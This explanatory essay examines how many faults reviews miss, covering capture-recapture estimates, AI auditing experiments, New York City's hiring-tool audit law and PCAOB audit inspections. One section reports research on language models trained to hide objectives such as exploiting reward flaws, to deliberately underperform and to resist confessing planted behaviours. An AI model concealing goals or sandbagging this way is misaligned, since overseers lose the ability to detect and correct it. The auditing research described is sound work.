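Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a system and another team, working separately, finds 10. Six faults are on both lists, so the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. If its 10 faults are half of the total, the total is 20 and 4 faults remain unseen. As a formula:

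estimated total = first team's faults × second team's faults ÷ shared faults = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With so few faults, the estimate is rough. It would be 24 if the teams had shared five faults, and about 17 if they had shared seven.

The method assumes that a fault the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other fault. That is rarely true, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 10 obvious faults, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 10 faults and both teams find 8.2 of the same ones, so the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12. Together the teams have already found about 12, so they would conclude that they had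 found nearly all the faults when about 8 remained, almost all of them obscure. If the company refused to give either team certain records, faults in those records would not affect the estimate.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose that in the first example, each team reported two false alarms that the other team did not. Without them, the estimate drops from 20 to 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13, and the teams have found 12 of those. Somebody therefore has to check each finding before doing the calculation, and decide when two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

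Pairing reviewers who work differently helps catch more faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a benchmark task whose reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models that the researchers used as auditors caught this, but the human experts had missed it. A second team of similar experts might well have missed it too. But very different reviewers may share few findings even when each is thorough, which makes the estimated total number of faults too high. The combined list of faults is still better, and for most purposes it matters more than the estimate.

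### Searching for a hidden objective

Planting faults avoids some of these problems because the experimenter knows what the faults are. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rewards it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

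Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a miss rate. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. Results can also depend on how much access a team has to the model. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Experiments with people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't search for it again.

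Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

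| Tools available to the agent | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated behaviour tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

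Even with the best tools, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. Two of the tools in the table made the agent perform worse. Honesty steering often led models to make false confessions, which the agent wasted effort pursuing. With the Petri summaries, the agent asked the models fewer questions of its own. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The agent also sometimes misread the evidence. The summaries for one model plainly described enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, but the agent took this for sycophancy.

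Repeating a review with the same method may add little. Using only chat, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. If that is the true rate, ten runs would have slightly less than an even chance of finding the bias. When the helper model wrote openings, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. At these rates, one run with the helper model is more likely to find the bias than ten runs with chat only.

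These success rates are little guide to false alarms, because the agent ended each run with ten guesses and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. An auditor who reported nine false faults and one real one to a developer would be judged more harshly. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may also have been real faults, because the researchers had not removed the original model's own quirks.

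### Counting false alarms

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did check the false alarms. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A flawed model might underestimate the risk for one group of patients, treat a known danger sign as protective, or change its prediction abruptly at an arbitrary age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could see only the models' predictions. Liu and Yang asked it to list problems but didn't tell it that any had been planted.

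Of 72 audits, 69 (96%) found the planted flaw. The 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%, wider than it would be for 72 separate models, because each model was audited three times and audits of the same model tend to succeed or fail together. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to expect.

The AI auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, although the researchers had expected no more than 10% to. Most of the failed reports described something that was really in the model but too small to pass, typically a step that changed the predicted odds by about 16% when the cut-off was about 28%. The rest, 15% of all the checkable reports, described things that were not in the model. The false-alarm rate is therefore 15% if trivial faults count as faults and 60% if they don't. The higher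 figure is probably more relevant to a hospital that has to investigate each report.

The 96% and the 58% in AuditBench also don't show which auditor is better, because the auditors tested different kinds of system. The stroke models take 25 inputs and return a number, so an auditor can test them systematically, whereas a chatbot can be asked anything, and a behaviour may appear only with certain users or topics. The flaws planted in the stroke models were also large. For example, those affecting a group of patients divided the predicted odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7.

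### Why planted faults may be easier to find

A miss rate measured on planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that they are. A fault planted by briefly training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of the model's internal workings, and may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually through ordinary training.

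The way researchers plant a fault can also greatly change the result. Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest had learned it from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. On the hardest type, no added tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor without access to its internals identified it (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). A developer that tests its auditors on models that readily reveal their faults could therefore unintentionally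 overstate how well those auditors perform.

Auditors in these experiments usually look for one fault in one model. In practice, a reviewer doesn't know how many faults there are, if any, and a fault may lie outside the model, like the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters for its contractors. Auditors can rarely be tested on natural faults that are already known, but Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark auditor on a set of tasks that the maintainers had independently corrected, and it found 14 of the 21 faults. This result is a better guide to ordinary reviews than results from planted faults, though the maintainers may have missed some faults too.

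A developer could run a similar experiment on document reviews by giving reviewers a draft risk report with five deliberate errors, such as a miscounted survey answer or a claim that an inactive safeguard was running, and counting how many they report. It would have to warn reviewers that the draft might contain deliberate errors, and correct the errors before publication. Some errors would also have to require company records to detect, or the experiment would measure only how carefully reviewers read.

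### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools used to choose whom to hire or promote, but the city has trouble checking the audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city that rely heavily on these tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but the law doesn't define an acceptable result.

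For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers a few months after the law took effect and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fourteen of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city had posted an audit.

The roughly 95% of employers for which the study found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to count, a judgment the law largely leaves to the employer. Others may have posted the audit where a student could not find it. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The replies also revealed two audits that the search had missed. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation,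 in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 comparisons fell below the 80% rule of thumb for adverse impact, yet people in the auditing industry told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market fail it. Several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because the fines for not posting come to at most $547,500 a year, whereas an unfavourable audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 80% before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. If employers publish mainly the favourable audits, readers will underestimate the bias in hiring tools even if every published number is correct.

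The city's own checks seem to have missed many problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results.

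If all 17 possible violations were real and included the one the city found, the city missed at least 16 of 17, or 94%. But the department declined to investigate them all fully. A second reviewer may find more because they are more thorough or because they raise more false alarms, and nobody can tell which until the individual cases are settled. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, which gives some reason to believe the Comptroller.

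The 32 companies were also the wrong sample for judging how well employers obey the law. They came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the sample left out every employer that hadn't posted one.

The department relied mostly on complaints to find other violations. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. So the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying, although the department argued there was no evidence of widespread violations. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints.

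These figures run only to June 2025, and enforcement may have improved since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement.

### How often financial auditors fall short

Financial auditors have detailed standards, long experience and a regulator that checks their work, so their record gives some idea of what AI reviewers might eventually achieve. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each large firm's audits every year. Its most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

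The "Big Four" firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that 26% of their inspected audits had such a deficiency in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In its 2025 inspections, PCAOB found deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits by Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026) and 8 of 64 by KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). Rates were much higher at the next two firms, with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Across all the firms PCAOB inspected, the rate was 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For audits of brokerage firms, which PCAOB inspects separately, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for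 2025.

None of these figures is strictly a miss rate, because a deficiency, as PCAOB points out, does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. The auditor's opinion may be correct but poorly supported, which is similar to how METR judged Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. The figures also cover only the audits that inspectors selected. They do show that experienced professionals with clear rules often sign opinions they haven't adequately supported. AI assurance reviewers lack both the experience and the rules, so it would be surprising if they did better.

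The sudden drop to 8% is ambiguous in the same way as a clean report, because either the audits improved or the inspectors found a smaller share of the faults. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the industry's view, says the firms are making progress on problems from earlier inspections. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, told CFO Dive that it had considered its old rate unacceptable and had focused on improving it.

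An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog questions whether better audits explain the fall. If the trend from earlier years had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%, and the article estimates that so large a fall would happen by chance about 1 time in 14,000. Meanwhile, the government had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. The article acknowledges that it is speculating about a confidential process. Ruling out chance doesn't favour either explanation, since better audits and softer inspections would both lower the rate. The regulator could find out which is right by having a separate team reinspect a random sample of the same audits without seeing the first team's results.

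### False comfort

Critics say that reviews that miss many faults are worse than no review, because people become less careful when they see a clean report. Defenders answer that reviews correct errors that would otherwise remain, and that people are more careful when they expect someone to check their work. Both effects can be real, and a simple calculation shows what determines which is larger.

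Suppose 30 of 100 AI systems have a serious fault, and without reviews each system would be used on 1,000 people. The faulty systems would affect 30,000 people. Now suppose reviewers catch 60% of the faults, close to the best rate in AuditBench, and developers repair every fault the reviewers catch. Twelve faulty systems remain, affecting 12,000 people. But if a clean report makes customers confident enough to use each system on 3,000 people, the 12 faulty systems affect 36,000 people, more than the 30,000 affected without reviews.

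In this example, the reviews reduce harm as long as they multiply use by less than 2.5 (1 divided by the miss rate of 0.4). With a miss rate of 94%, as in New York by the Comptroller's count, an increase in use of just over 6% would cancel the benefit. The criticism that reviews give false comfort is therefore strongest for superficial reviews that many people trust. A reviewer can weaken this criticism by publishing what the review could not have detected, so that readers rely on the review less, but this works only if they read that part.

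There is reasonable evidence that reviews correct errors. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after METR's questions led it to discover that a statement about the model's training might be false. The evidence that reviews deter errors is more mixed. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers had stopped using automated hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. *Null Compliance* reports that one company still used such tools, but not for jobs in the city. Dropping a tool may protect applicants from bias, or it may return them to equally biased recruiters whom nobody audits. Either way, the employers have avoided the audit without necessarily becoming more careful.

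### Evidence that reviews reduce harm

Finding faults reduces harm only if someone repairs them and fewer people are harmed as a result, so counting the faults that reviewers find doesn't show whether reviews work. The factory experiment in Gujarat came closest to showing a benefit, since plants whose auditors were more independent cut their pollution. There is little comparable evidence for AI assurance. Kim and colleagues cite research which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

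The framework's pilots at Carnegie Mellon do not show how many faults reviews miss, and the researchers who ran them describe the results as exploratory. They say that a proper test of effectiveness would require researchers to choose organisations at random, diagnose faults with the framework, help the organisations repair them, and repeat the assurance over time to see whether the systems improved more than under other approaches. However, organisations might learn to score well on the framework without becoming safer. It would be better to measure something outside the review, such as wrongful refusals of housing assistance, counted by people who don't know which organisations were reviewed. The counters would also have to search equally hard in reviewed and unreviewed organisations, because a recently reviewed organisation may notice and report more of its own incidents.

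If 20% of unreviewed systems caused a serious incident within a year and reviews cut that to 10%, such a study would need about 200 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size is feasible for hiring tools or hospital software. New York could have done something like it by introducing its law for a random half of employers first and comparing whom the two halves hired.

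Comparing reviewed companies with unreviewed ones is not feasible when only a few companies build the most capable models, and the worst harms that reviewers worry about there may never have happened. Researchers could instead choose at random which of a company's internal systems get an outside review, then have a second team examine all of them a few months later. If the second team found at least as many serious faults in the reviewed systems as in the others, the reviews would probably not be worth much. Finding fewer would be weaker evidence that reviews work, because it would only show that they reduce the faults a second team can find, and both teams might miss the same ones.
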